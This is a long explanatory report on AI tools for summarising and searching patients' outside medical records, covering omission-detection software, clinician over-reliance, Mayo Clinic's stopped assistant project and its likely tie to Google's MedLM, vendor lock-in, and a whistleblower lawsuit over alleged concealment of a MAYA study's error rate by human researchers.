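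A more recent test was less encouraging. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI judges with experts on German clinical texts. In one task, the judges looked for errors in letters to cancer patients. The best one missed about 10% of the errors that experts considered major or critical and raised many false alarms. The worst, a model built for medicine, missed 87%. In another task, scoring summaries of medical reports, the judge that Pakull and colleagues examined most closely tended to rate accuracy higher and thoroughness lower than the experts did.

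All six judges were models that a hospital can download and run itself, and the texts came from one hospital, so the best commercial models might do better in English. Still, a high average agreement can hide a judge's tendency to rate accuracy too generously. I would trust an AI judge more to choose which summaries a person should check than to decide that a summary needs no check.

### Software that looks for omissions

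OmitEHR, also from Stanford, is one of the newest attempts to detect omissions directly. It learns from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. Lin and colleagues trained it on records from 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from a patient's notes a clinician would include in a summary. For a new patient, it picks the 100 sentences that seem most important, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers each one. Sentences missing from the summary are possible omissions.

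Two clinicians reviewed the ten most important possible omissions for each of 25 AI summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary, compared with 3.3 when a general language model chose the sentences. Both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. The check took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents.

These results show that OmitEHR can find real omissions, but nobody read the full records to count the ones it missed, so the share it finds is unknown. The clinicians also saw a short AI-written explanation beside each possible omission, which may have made them more willing to confirm it. A model that learns from clinicians' past summaries will learn to overlook what those clinicians tended to overlook.

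Mayo might be well placed to try something similar. Its nurses have spent years writing summaries of outside medical records, and a model could learn from them which facts Mayo's staff consider important.

CARE, another Stanford system, marks both kinds of error. It puts red flags on summary sentences that seem to lack support and blue flags on sentences in the record that seem important but missing from the summary. CARE scores each sentence in the record for importance and for how likely the summary is to have left it out, then flags those that exceed a threshold on both scores. Bedi and colleagues set the thresholds using documents with known omissions, so that on average CARE leaves no more than 15% of a document's omissions unflagged, with 95% confidence. This guarantee holds only if new documents resemble the ones used to set the thresholds, and it relies on a language model's labels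 of what counts as an omission.

CARE can flag too much text to save a physician much reading. For one hospital's discharge summaries, it flagged an average of 236 sentences per patient, about two thirds of the source text. A hospital could reduce the number of flags by accepting a higher risk of missed omissions, but no setting avoids this trade-off.

In a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews, CARE raised the share of omissions caught during review from 50.4% to 79.0% without adding time. But the share that clinicians detected themselves rose only to 60.3%, which suggests that they still passed over some omissions the software had flagged.

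### Whether clinicians open the links

Source links help only when a physician opens them. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians answered questions about patients with heart failure, using AI summaries with references to the original notes. They valued the references, but they relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions. They also complained about having to scroll to the bottom of the summary to see where a statement came from.

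The physicians' trust in the summaries seems to have been justified, since their answers were correct 88.0% of the time with the summary and 86.4% with the record alone. They also relied on the summaries less for some of the riskier questions, such as whether a patient had a reason to avoid a common type of heart drug.

Over-reliance on AI shows only when the AI is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues tested for it by giving 27 radiologists incorrect AI suggestions on 12 of 40 mammograms. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), when the AI was wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on their own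 and 50% of the time with its advice. A version that withheld some of its predictions raised their accuracy only to 55%.

Neither experiment involved record summaries, so the numbers don't carry over directly. The problem could easily be worse with summaries, because a radiologist can look at the mammogram and disagree with the AI, whereas a physician who reads a summary instead of the record may have nothing to compare it with. Some errors also take expertise to notice. When clinicians tested Duke University's Scout, which cites a source for every claim, the model sometimes added up drug doses incorrectly. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot these mistakes.

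Better software may not reduce the number of errors that physicians miss. Delegates at a workshop held by Britain's medicines regulator warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable, according to *One note in three* (2026). Suppose a tool makes ten serious errors in every 100 summaries and physicians catch seven, so three get through. If an improved version makes only four errors, but physicians check less and catch just one, three still get through.

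Checking every statement also takes time. If a physician needs 30 seconds to open a link and read the passage, a 20-statement summary takes 10 minutes to check, which could use up all the time saving that Ryu described for a simple case. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts in 24 cases and changed only about 8% of the content. They still reported no significant time saving, because they had to verify all of it.

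A reasonable compromise is to check the statements that could do the most harm if wrong. *One note in three*, which examined notes drafted by ambient documentation software, recommends reading the allergies and medications closely before signing. If five of the 20 statements concern allergies or medications, checking them takes two and a half minutes.

A fixed template can also help with some omissions. The heart failure summaries followed a list of items that specialists had chosen in advance, so a physician could notice if one was empty. A physician who sees a blank line next to "allergies" knows to ask the patient about them, but probably wouldn't think to ask after reading a fluent paragraph that never mentions them. But a template covers only what its designers expected to matter, and one for heart patients might well have no line for cirrhosis.

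## The record-summary project that Mayo stopped, and its reliance on a medical AI model

Mayo stopped its generative AI assistant for outside medical records and kept the rival search project, probably Record Time. The assistant was meant to summarise a patient's full record and let clinicians ask questions about it in ordinary language. Richard Gray explained the decision to Becker's Hospital Review in August 2026.

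Gray, a cancer surgeon, had found the generative AI project more appealing. But he said that the "health-specific frontier model" it relied on did not perform as expected, and the technology partner decided to stop investing in the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Gray didn't name the partner or the model, or explain how the model fell short. It's unclear whether the partner stopped investing because of the poor performance or caused it by no longer improving the model.

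The assistant project depended on its language model far more than the search project did. A search tool with a weak model still gives the physician organised pages to search. But when an assistant's model is unreliable, the physician has to check its answers against the pages, which is the work the assistant was supposed to remove.

Still, Gray's preference was reasonable. A physician can search only for what they think to look for, whereas a good summary might include a heart patient's cirrhosis without anyone asking. Record Time, the project that continued, now writes summaries too.

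Mayo supported two teams with the same goal, though it had plenty of ideas to choose from. Its staff sent in 250 proposals when it asked for generative AI projects, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JPM24*. If Mayo had funded only the more exciting of the two record projects, it would have had to start again when the model failed.

### Google's medical models at Mayo

Google is an obvious candidate for the unnamed partner. In September 2019, Google and Mayo announced a 10-year partnership, and Mayo called Google Cloud the "cornerstone of its digital transformation". The American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026) describes what Mayo received, including access to Google's AI tools and engineers. The partnership also supports Mayo Clinic Platform, which lets outside developers bring their algorithms to de-identified patient data (with names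 and other identifying details removed) while the data stay at Mayo.

In June 2023, Google Cloud (2023) announced that Mayo was an early adopter of its Enterprise Search in Generative AI App Builder, which searches an organisation's own documents and databases and uses generative AI to present the results conversationally. Cris Ross, Mayo's chief information officer, said such tools could give access to information that is hard to search, "from a patient's complex medical history to their imaging, genomics, and labs". Mayo planned to test different uses over the following months, according to Fudzilla's *Google expands intelligent cloud into healthcare*. This work sounds close to what both of Gray's teams were attempting, but neither Google nor Mayo appears to have published the results.

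Mayo was also trying Med-PaLM 2, a Google model made for medicine. Shin (2023), in *Google wants its A.I. to transform health care next*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Google had been testing the model since April and was piloting it at Mayo. She didn't describe what Mayo's staff used it for.

Med-PaLM 2 was a large language model that Google had adapted to answer medical questions. Its predecessor, Med-PaLM, was the first AI system to score above 60% on questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination, according to Google Research. Med-PaLM 2 scored about 85%, according to The Decoder's *Google releases MedLM models for healthcare AI applications*. In Google's own research, physicians compared its answers with other physicians' on nine criteria and preferred the model's on eight.

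Greg Corrado, a Google research director who worked on Med-PaLM 2, told the Journal he would not yet want this kind of technology in his "family's health care journey".

### What MedLM was, and what Google let customers do with it

In December 2023, Google released MedLM, two models built on Med-PaLM 2 for healthcare organisations. MedLM-large was for complex tasks, while MedLM-medium was faster and could take in longer documents.

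Google made both models by fine-tuning, which means training a general model further on specialized examples. These included medical summaries and medical questions with answers. Google Cloud's *MedLM* model card, a document describing the model's training and risks, lists several sets of exam questions, along with de-identified notes and transcripts that Google had licensed.

The hospital company HCA Healthcare was an early customer. MedCity News (2023) reported that HCA was piloting the medium model at four emergency departments, where an app recorded doctors' conversations with patients and the model helped draft the notes.

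According to Google Cloud's *MedLM models overview*, customers could use MedLM to draft summaries from existing documents, but a person had to review, edit and approve each draft. Customers could not use it "for clinical purposes", give it directly to patients or treat it as a medical device. Google's examples of banned uses included analysing a patient's records to list treatment options.

It isn't clear whether Google permitted summaries of outside medical records. Google allowed the model to draft text from existing documents, but a physician would read the summary to decide how to treat the patient. Asking the model whether a particular patient can take a blood thinner seems even closer to a banned use. Google allowed non-clinical research, so Mayo could have tested an assistant on old records, but using one for real visits might have required a separate agreement.

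MedLM also had trouble with long text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Google Cloud's *MedLM API* equates 100 tokens with roughly 60 to 80 words. CloudPrice, a price-comparison site, lists a limit of about 8,000 tokens for the large model and 33,000 for the medium one.

On those figures, the large model could process at most about 6,400 words. The faxed records in Mayo's heart study averaged about 8,000 words, so the average file would not have fitted. The medium model could process 20,000 to 26,000 words, or about 100 to 130 pages at the density of those faxes, so it would have needed at least four passes to read a 500-page file.

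Software can summarise each part of a file and then combine the summaries, but it may lose facts. Suppose page 40 lists a blood thinner and page 460 records that a doctor stopped it after a bleed. The model reads the two pages in separate passes. If its summary of the later pages omits the drug because the patient no longer takes it, the combined summary will show the patient as still taking it.

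### When Google withdrew it

Google announced on 14 May 2025 that it was retiring MedLM and would end access on 29 September, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*. MedLM had been on sale for less than two years.

Google gave no reason in the notice. In December 2023, it had planned to add models from Gemini, its newer general-purpose family, to MedLM, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Google unveils MedLM generative AI models for healthcare*. But in the month it announced MedLM's retirement, it also retired a separate service for processing medical language and directed users to the ordinary Gemini models, according to Google Cloud's *淘汰功能*, a Chinese-language list of retired features. Google probably thought its general models had made the older medical products unnecessary.

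Six days after the notice about MedLM, Google added MedGemma to its catalogue. MedGemma is a family of medical models that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

### Was this the model Gray meant?

No public source confirms that the stopped project used Med-PaLM 2 or MedLM, but a fair amount of evidence supports that inference. Google was Mayo's main technology partner and had tested a medical model there. It sold MedLM for summarising documents and answering questions, the stopped project's intended tasks. It then withdrew MedLM, which matches Gray's description of a partner that stopped investing in its model.

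But Mayo has worked on health-specific models with other companies. It collaborated with Microsoft Research on a model for chest X-ray reports, according to Mayo Clinic, and with the chip company Cerebras Systems. An X-ray model is a poor match for a tool that summarises full records, but Mayo may also have had an unannounced partner. Gray didn't say when the project ended, so it's impossible to check whether that coincided with MedLM's retirement. Google also banned clinical use of MedLM, which makes it a slightly odd choice for a tool that physicians would use before visits.

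Among the partners Mayo has named, Google is probably the best match for the project's partner. If Google was the partner, the project's failure did not end their wider relationship, which the American Hospital Association was still describing in July 2026.

### Why a model can pass the exam and fail on the record

A sample question in Google Cloud's *Create MedLM prompts* describes a 65-year-old man who has severe back pain and can't move his left leg. Scans show something pressing on a nerve between two bones of the lower spine. The model has to choose which of four structures is most likely responsible. The answer is the soft centre of a spinal disc. The question gives all the necessary facts in a few sentences, so a model with some knowledge of anatomy can answer it.

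If the same man came to Mayo with 300 pages of records, the scan report might be on page 212 and another hospital's copy, with a different date, on page 87. An earlier doctor might have blamed his hip, and forty pages might concern his diabetes. No one would have written a question pointing to the scan. The model would have to find the report and recognise that it mattered before it could use its knowledge of anatomy.

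Exam questions don't require a model to find the relevant facts, because the question writers have already chosen them. Most of an outside record is probably irrelevant to the visit, as Mayo's heart study suggested, so a model summarising one has to leave most of it out. Exam questions also usually have no scanning errors or duplicate documents.

Google's sample summary task was closer to hospital work but still much easier than summarizing an outside record. The model had to fill in 12 fields from a single note about one visit, and write "Not available" if the note didn't give the patient's name. This tests whether a model can find facts in a short document, but not whether it can decide which of three hospitals had the latest information.

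Medical knowledge may even cause some errors. A model that has learned which drugs heart failure patients usually take might add one to a patient's summary when it isn't in the record. Choosing the most typical answer often works on an exam, but unusual patients may have come to Mayo because the typical answer was wrong for them.

Results for GPT-4, OpenAI's general model, are some evidence of a gap between answering medical exam questions and summarizing records. GPT-4 scored about as well as Med-PaLM 2 on exam questions, as Shin noted. Yet Williams and colleagues found omissions in 47% of its summaries of emergency visits, and those records were probably shorter and tidier than a patient's history from several hospitals. Med-PaLM 2 might have done better on such summaries, but its exam score alone would be a weak reason to expect that.

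### Making the model replaceable

Gray's lesson was to avoid having a single option and "vendor lock-in on a single underlying intelligence engine". Vendor lock-in means that a customer can't change suppliers without major cost or disruption. He favored keeping the ability to switch because companies' plans change and models' performance changes over time.

More than a year before Google announced that it would retire MedLM, it upgraded the system that ran MedLM-large and warned customers that the model's responses "might be slightly different". A hospital that had tested its summaries before the upgrade would have had to test them again, even though it had changed nothing itself.

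Providers also retire general models. Google Cloud marked Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet as deprecated in January 2025, but a newer Claude model became available on the platform the next month, so customers had an obvious replacement. MedLM's customers could choose between a general model and MedGemma, which they could run themselves, but they would have had to run new tests with either one.

A health system can also drop a good tool because another supplier offers something similar. According to Stanford Report (2026), Stanford Medicine used its own AI summary tool routinely for six months after a pilot, then switched it off in April 2026, before its electronic health record supplier released a comparable one.

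A record tool can be easier to switch to another language model if its developers keep the model separate from the rest of the tool. The page images, extracted text and dates stay in the hospital's own database. When a physician asks for a summary, the tool sends the relevant text and instructions to a small piece of software called an adapter, which puts the request into the format the model requires. To change models, developers write a new adapter and leave the rest of the tool unchanged.

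Without this separation, even switching from one Google model to another can take some work. In *Using MedLM with google-genai lib*, a developer asked whether Google's Gen AI programming kit could run MedLM and was told it couldn't. The medium MedLM model could also produce answers of up to 8,192 tokens, while the large one was limited to 1,024. A 2,000-word summary might therefore have been complete from the medium model but cut off by the large one.

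The search index can also tie a hospital to one supplier. The numbers that one model produces for search by meaning generally can't be used with another model, so if the supplier withdraws that model, the hospital has to convert all its passages again. This mostly takes computer time if the hospital has kept the original text, but a hospital that kept only the numbers would have no text to convert.

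Testing a replacement model is harder than installing it. A prompt, the written instructions to a model, may work well with one model and badly with another, so a hospital needs a fixed set of records on which to compare the models.

Suppose clinicians have marked 1,000 important facts in 100 old records. The current model includes 850 of them in its summaries and the new one includes 880, but the current model misses two drug allergies and the new one misses nine. A single average score would hide this problem, and the hospital should probably not switch yet. The developers could change the instructions and test again, or have separate software list the allergies.

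Keeping a second model ready costs money because staff must test it and update its instructions. It also discourages fine-tuning, because a hospital can't transfer that training from one company's model to another's. Gray's advice therefore makes the most sense when models are close in quality. If one model is far better than the rest, a hospital might reasonably accept some dependence on it.

Large cloud platforms make it easier to switch AI models. By 2025, Google's platform offered models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek as well as Google's own, so a hospital could change models without moving its patients' data, though it would still depend on Google for the platform. A hospital can reduce that dependence by downloading a model such as MedGemma, which it can keep running even if Google stops developing it, but it then has to supply the computers and staff.

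### Mayo's new medical model with Microsoft

In June 2026, Mayo announced that it would build another health-specific frontier model with Microsoft. Mayo will own the model, and Microsoft will supply AI engineering and computing. Microsoft also plans to sell access to the model through its cloud service, Azure.

The model will learn from Mayo's de-identified patient data. It will also learn from research and the expertise of Mayo's clinicians, according to Duffy's *People are flooding AI chatbots with health questions*. Mayo and Microsoft want the model to combine different kinds of clinical data and support earlier diagnoses and more personal treatment decisions. They hope to use it in tools for Mayo's clinicians, license it to other hospitals, and build an assistant for patients on Mayo's website. It could also improve the health answers of Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot.

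Summarising outside medical records would fit the plan to combine clinical data, but the announcement doesn't mention it. Mayo's own clinicians will test the model first. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, told Duffy that making the model accurate enough for high-stakes questions and consumer use would take "many years". Neither side disclosed how much it is spending.

Unlike in the project that failed, Mayo owns the model, so Microsoft presumably couldn't withdraw it as Google withdrew MedLM. But Mayo could still depend on Microsoft for computers to run the model and engineers to improve it. The public announcement doesn't specify whether Mayo could move the model to another cloud company, and if Microsoft stopped contributing, the model might fall further behind each year.

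Ownership could also create a different kind of lock-in. Mayo will have spent money and years of staff time on the model and may earn licence fees from it, so its managers might be reluctant to use a general model even if one later turned out to summarise records better. The best protection would be to compare both models on the same records and have clinicians judge the summaries without knowing which model wrote them.

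Neither organisation appears to have published test results for the model since June. In October, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented a different system, MAI-DxO, which worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Doing well on simulated cases would not show that a model can read outside medical records. The system gets a clear answer whenever it asks for a fact in a simulated case, but in an outside record the answer may be on a page that the software can't read.

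### Specialised and general models compared

The main argument for a specialised model is that it can be trained on data that general models lack. General models learn from huge amounts of public text, but hospitals don't publish their patients' histories. Mayo has followed many patients with rare and complicated diseases for years, and a model trained on those histories might learn patterns that textbooks don't describe.

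Medical images provide some of the clearest evidence of what medical training can add. After fine-tuning, the small MedGemma 4B matched or beat the best published results at writing chest X-ray reports, according to Google Research's *MedGemma*. Google Research's *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* reports that the model's successor classified findings on MRI scans with 65% accuracy, up from 51%, and findings on CT scans with 61%, up from 58%. It still makes many mistakes at that level of accuracy. The MRI and CT results come from Google's internal tests, which compare one medical model with another, so they don't show how a general model would have done.

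Specialised models can also be cheaper. In 2025, the larger MedGemma 27B scored 87.7% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. According to BiopharmaTrend's *Google Expands MedGemma Collection With Multimodal Health AI Models for Open Development*, this was within three points of DeepSeek R1, a much larger general model, at a tenth of the running cost. That saving could matter more than the difference in scores to a hospital that processes tens of millions of pages a year.

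However, three general models, DeepSeek R1, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, were more accurate than MedGemma 27B on MedQA, according to heise online's *Medicine*. They were also much larger, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, and a medical model of the same size might have done better. But a hospital has to choose among the models that exist, and companies spend far more on general ones because they can sell them to every industry.

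Medical training doesn't guarantee that a model will read medical documents better, either. In the 2026 test by Pakull and colleagues, the AI judge that did worst on letters to cancer patients was a model built for medicine. One weak model doesn't discredit medical models in general, but it is a reason to test one before relying on it.

Google had already given MedLM's customers similar advice. It expected a general model to perform about as well as MedLM on tasks that use medical data but don't require medical expertise, and it encouraged customers to try both.

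Much of the work on outside medical records seems to be of that kind. Finding where one document ends, reading a smudged date and spotting duplicate pages don't require medical knowledge. Deciding whether an old heart operation matters for this visit does, but general models now have a lot of medical knowledge. For a tool like Record Time, a strong general model that can take in a long file is probably the better starting point, with a specialised model added for scans or wherever tests on Mayo's own records show it helps.

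## MAYA, the record assistant at the centre of a lawsuit

MAYA is an AI assistant that Mayo's staff can ask about a patient's record in ordinary language. It became widely known through a lawsuit. In July 2026 Traci Tamiko Eto, a former research director at Mayo, alleged that a team studying MAYA had tried to hide a 67% error rate. No court has decided whether the allegation is true, and it is unclear from public accounts of her complaint what the 67% is a percentage of.

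### What Mayo has published about MAYA

Mayo has published very little about MAYA. The web page *Welcome to world of MAYA* describes MAYA Clinical as a "natural language conversational interface" to Mayo's Longitudinal Patient Record, which follows a patient across visits. A physician could presumably type "When was her last colonoscopy?" and get an answer without opening old notes. The page directs staff who need the medical record itself to another program, Plummer Chart, so MAYA seems to be for quick questions.

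The page doesn't name the language model behind MAYA or mention whether its answers link to their sources. It also doesn't state whether the Longitudinal Patient Record includes scanned outside medical records. If the record leaves them out, MAYA can't help with the faxes and PDFs that Record Time was built for.

Mayo Clinic also lists a study called *Performance of Mayo Clinic Digital Assistant (Maya)*, which was meant to test how well MAYA helps with "data retrieval". The participants were Mayo employees. All of them could ask MAYA about material on Mayo's intranet, such as how to set up a laptop, but only those who already had access to the electronic health record could ask about patients.

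The study took place at Mayo's Arizona campus and is closed for enrollment. Mayo last updated the eligibility rules in June 2024 and lists no publications. The listing doesn't include the number of participants or define a correct answer. Such omissions are normal in a short public listing, but they mean nobody outside Mayo can use it to check Eto's figure. The study is probably the one in the lawsuit, since the tool and the period match, although the press accounts don't give its title.

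No public source seems to connect MAYA to Record Time. MAYA could be the generative AI project that Mayo stopped, which was also an assistant for asking questions about a patient's record. That project depended on an outside partner's medical model, while MAYA's welcome page credits "Mayo Clinic data and technology" and mentions no partner. But a welcome page might well leave out a supplier. Until someone at Mayo confirms a connection, the allegations about MAYA are not evidence about why the other project ended or about Record Time's accuracy.

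### What Eto alleges about the study

Eto joined Mayo in December 2023 as director of research operations, in charge of 36 employees and three managers, according to Romero (2026), in *AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints*. Part of her job was to bring Mayo's research into line with the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI. *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, by Eto, Miller and colleagues, two of whom work at Mayo, proposed a three-stage framework for reviewing AI research. The title suggests that she wanted such reviews to be efficient and did not favour paperwork for its own sake.

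Eto filed her complaint on 6 July 2026 in the federal court in Minnesota. DHInsights' *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Mayo Clinic's AI puts patient data, safety at risk* (2026) gives the fullest account of its claims about MAYA. Eto alleges that in November 2024 she reported that the study team had overstated what MAYA could do and deleted results that made it look bad. She says she also reported that the team had put unapproved medical software into use in the same live clinical work as MAYA.

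She also alleges that the administrator of research shared services and the senior chair of the institutional review board (IRB) approved the study anyway and exempted it from IRB review. The board must review research on human subjects before it starts unless an exemption applies. When she pressed the administrator, he allegedly told her he wasn't willing to spend the "political capital" needed to fix the problem.

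Eto also alleges that ten other whistleblower reports raised concerns about the study. This may be the strongest part of her account of MAYA, because it doesn't depend on her word alone. According to DHInsights, all ten alleged that people on the study were trying to conceal the 67% figure. But MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* describes ten reports of "similar concerns", which included the 67% allegation, so perhaps only some of them mentioned the figure.

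The ten reports aren't public, and they may come from fewer than ten people. Even ten people could all be repeating one spreadsheet they saw or heard about. The figure would be hard to dismiss if several of them had scored MAYA's answers separately and got similar results. If they all relied on one early test, the ten reports would add little to what that test showed.

### What a 67% error rate could mean

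None of the press accounts specifies what the 67% is a share of. It might be the questions staff asked, the facts in MAYA's answers or the patients whose records staff asked about. The same set of answers can give very different percentages depending on which of these is counted.

Suppose researchers test an assistant on 30 patients' records. They ask ten questions about each patient, and each answer contains five facts, which makes 300 answers and 1,500 facts. The assistant gets 25 facts wrong, each in a different answer, and those answers concern 20 of the patients.

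| What the researchers count | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 25 of 1,500 | 1.7% |
| Answers with at least one wrong fact | 25 of 300 | 8.3% |
| Patients with at least one wrong answer | 20 of 30 | 67% |

An assistant with the results in this table would need checking, but a physician might still find it useful. Its results also wouldn't be unusual. Williams and colleagues, who also counted whole summaries, found omissions in 47% of those GPT-4 wrote.

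If the 67% is a share of answers, MAYA was much worse. It would have got 200 of the 300 answers wrong, and a physician would have to look up nearly everything again. If the 67% is a share of facts, MAYA was worse still. With two facts in three wrong and the errors independent, only about one in 250 answers containing five facts would be entirely correct. Staff would probably have noticed that almost immediately, so this reading seems the least likely.

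An error rate per patient also depends on how many questions people ask, even when the assistant's accuracy stays the same. If an assistant gets 10.5% of its answers wrong and the errors are independent, about 67% of patients will have at least one wrong answer after ten questions, compared with 28% after three.

#### When the assistant finds nothing

The registered study was about retrieving data, so the researchers also had to decide how to score a reply such as "not found". In a second invented test of 300 questions, the assistant answers 120, getting 20 of them wrong, and replies that it found nothing for the other 180. The record doesn't contain the answer to 160 of those 180 questions, and the assistant missed the answer to the other 20.

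| How the researchers score "not found" | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always an error | 200 of 300 | 67% |
| Left out of the count | 20 of 120 | 17% |
| An error only if the record contains the answer | 40 of 300 | 13% |

The last method is the fairest, but it takes the most work because someone has to read the record to check whether the answer was there. The first is easy to apply but penalizes honest answers. The second leaves out the 20 questions where the assistant missed information, which could include a drug allergy.

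MAYA's access rules mean that it should refuse to answer questions about a patient from an employee without access to patient records. A researcher who scored every refusal as a failure would count this working privacy control as an error.

#### Which answers went into the count

The figure may come from voluntary staff ratings rather than a planned test. Suppose staff ask an assistant 1,000 questions and rate only 30 of the answers, marking 20 as wrong. Then 67% of the ratings are bad, but the share of all answers that are wrong could be anywhere from 2% to 99%, because nobody checked the other 970. People are more likely to rate an answer that annoyed them, so the ratings would probably make the tool look worse than it was.

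Researchers also sometimes choose hard questions to find out where a tool fails. A 67% error rate on those questions would be a poor measure of how often it errs in ordinary use. And since staff could ask MAYA about laptops as well as patients, the figure could include errors on both kinds of question. A wrong answer about a laptop is far less serious than one about a blood thinner, which could kill a patient.

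An error rate is also less certain when it is based on few answers. Six wrong answers out of nine is 67%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 30% or as high as 93%. With 200 wrong out of 300, the range narrows to roughly 61% to 72%.

Deleting wrong answers can lower an error rate without making the assistant any better. If a team has 200 wrong answers out of 300 and deletes 150 of the wrong ones, it is left with 50 wrong out of 150, and the error rate falls from 67% to 33%. Some exclusions are legitimate, such as duplicate questions or results from a day when the system was down. The usual test is whether the team wrote its exclusion rules before it saw the answers and whether it reported how many it removed. Nothing public shows whether the MAYA team did either.

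The unit matters less for the charge of concealment. If researchers deleted results because they were unfavourable, that would be misconduct even if the 67% came from a harsh way of scoring a fairly good tool. But readers can't infer from the figure that MAYA was wrong two times out of three, or that it harmed two thirds of patients. The figure also dates from 2024 at the latest, if Eto's account of when she reported the problems is right. Language models have improved a lot since then, and Mayo may have replaced the one in MAYA.

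### Whether the study needed IRB review

Federal rules for research on people exempt some low-risk studies from IRB review, including many surveys and many studies of existing medical records, so an exemption is not suspicious in itself. Hospitals usually have someone in the IRB's office decide whether a study qualifies, so it would not be odd for an IRB chair to make that decision. A study in which employees try out a search tool and researchers score the answers sounds like it might qualify.

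However, the exemption would be hard to defend if the study was testing the alleged medical software on real patients' care. The exemptions for surveys and existing records don't cover research that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, which includes trials of unapproved medical devices. These devices can include software as a medical device, which serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical machine.

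Since 2016, US law has excluded some software that supports a professional's decision from the definition of a medical device, provided that the professional can review the basis for its recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. An assistant that finds a patient's last kidney test and shows the page is probably not a device, but one that tells a physician to stop a drug without showing why probably is.

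It isn't clear whether this software needed FDA clearance, or even whether it was MAYA. DHInsights describes it as separate software that ran alongside MAYA without regulatory clearance. MPR News calls it an "unsanctioned" software device that compromised data security, which could also mean that Mayo's own IT department hadn't approved it. KROC-AM News, which quotes the complaint, mentions only "deployment of a software tool without proper oversight". A court would need to know what the software did to decide whether its use violated FDA rules or Mayo's internal rules.

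IRB review might not have exposed the error rate anyway. An IRB mainly looks at a study's plan, including its risks and whether participants give proper consent. It could have required the MAYA team to report errors, or to keep the tool out of live care until the results were in. But if a team deletes results after an IRB approves the plan, the IRB may never find out unless somebody tells it.

### Her other allegations

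MAYA is one of several examples in the complaint. Eto's first dispute at Mayo, in early 2024, was about how Mayo Clinic Platform de-identifies patient data. She thought the IRB should have reviewed some of the steps. By her account, she was told that another review would slow down research and make Mayo lose its lead over competitors, and nobody said she had misread the rules. MPR News attributes this reply to her supervisor, while DHInsights attributes it to the IRB's chair.

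DHInsights also reports these allegations:

- Someone instructed Eto to approve the sale of patients' biospecimens, such as tissue or blood samples, to a commercial buyer without IRB review.
- A project funded by the National Institutes of Health would have put patients' genome data into a widely accessible database, although their consent forms didn't cover this.
- The IRB's chair sent one study to a panel that he expected to be accommodating. The administrator defended him by saying that he had "Commander's intent", which is not an exemption in any federal rule.

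The complaint also alleges that surgeons used a high-risk experimental device that the IRB had never reviewed in a heart operation in July 2024. *Somebody was on that operating table*, in the compliance newsletter ethicaledge, argues that this deserves more attention than the 67%. That's a fair point, because the rules on experimental devices are much clearer than the rules on record assistants. The one exception that might apply, for a single emergency, still requires a report to the IRB within five working days. The newsletter adds that nobody has reported a proven injury to a patient in the case.

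### What Eto is suing over

Eto is suing over how Mayo treated her after she raised these concerns. She took them to Mayo's legal department in February 2025 and alleges that managers began retaliating within days by dropping her from leadership meetings. Fierce Healthcare's *Former Mayo Clinic research director sues system over alleged retaliation* reports that Mayo put her on a performance plan in April on the grounds that she was a "poor cultural fit". Mayo demoted her in July, according to MedCity News. She then took medical leave for anxiety and depression, which Mayo allegedly refused until she hired a lawyer.

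On 2 September 2025, about halfway through that leave, Mayo told her it was cutting her job. (MPR News gives September 2024, but the notice would then predate the report that supposedly provoked it.) She alleges that the cut affected nobody else. She applied for 15 other jobs at Mayo, got one interview, and lost her job on 1 December.

Romero reports that in March 2025, Mayo gave Eto a $7,000 raise and a note that called her a "valuable partner". Her lawyers can ask why Mayo found fault with her only weeks later. Mayo's lawyers can reply that an employer seeking revenge in February doesn't usually give a raise in March. But large employers often decide raises months ahead, so perhaps neither side should rely on it too much.

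#### Retaliation under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act is the main federal law against cheating the government out of money. It applies to a research dispute because Mayo has to attest, for each federal grant, that it follows the rules on human subjects, privacy and IRB review. If Mayo attested to this while knowingly breaking the rules, it could have obtained the money through a false statement. DHInsights reports that, according to the complaint, about $498 million of Mayo's research funding comes from federal and state governments.

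This law lets a private person sue on the government's behalf, and the court then has to decide whether the fraud happened. Reports of Eto's suit describe only a claim under another part of the law, which forbids employers from punishing people for trying to stop such fraud. Broadly, she has to show that she raised concerns the law protects, that Mayo knew about them, and that Mayo punished her for raising them.

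She generally doesn't have to prove fraud. A sincere and reasonable belief that it occurred is usually enough. Mintz's *Preventing False Claims Act Retaliation Claims* (2026), a law firm's advice to health care employers, says retaliation claims are easier to prove than fraud and often survive when the fraud allegations fail.

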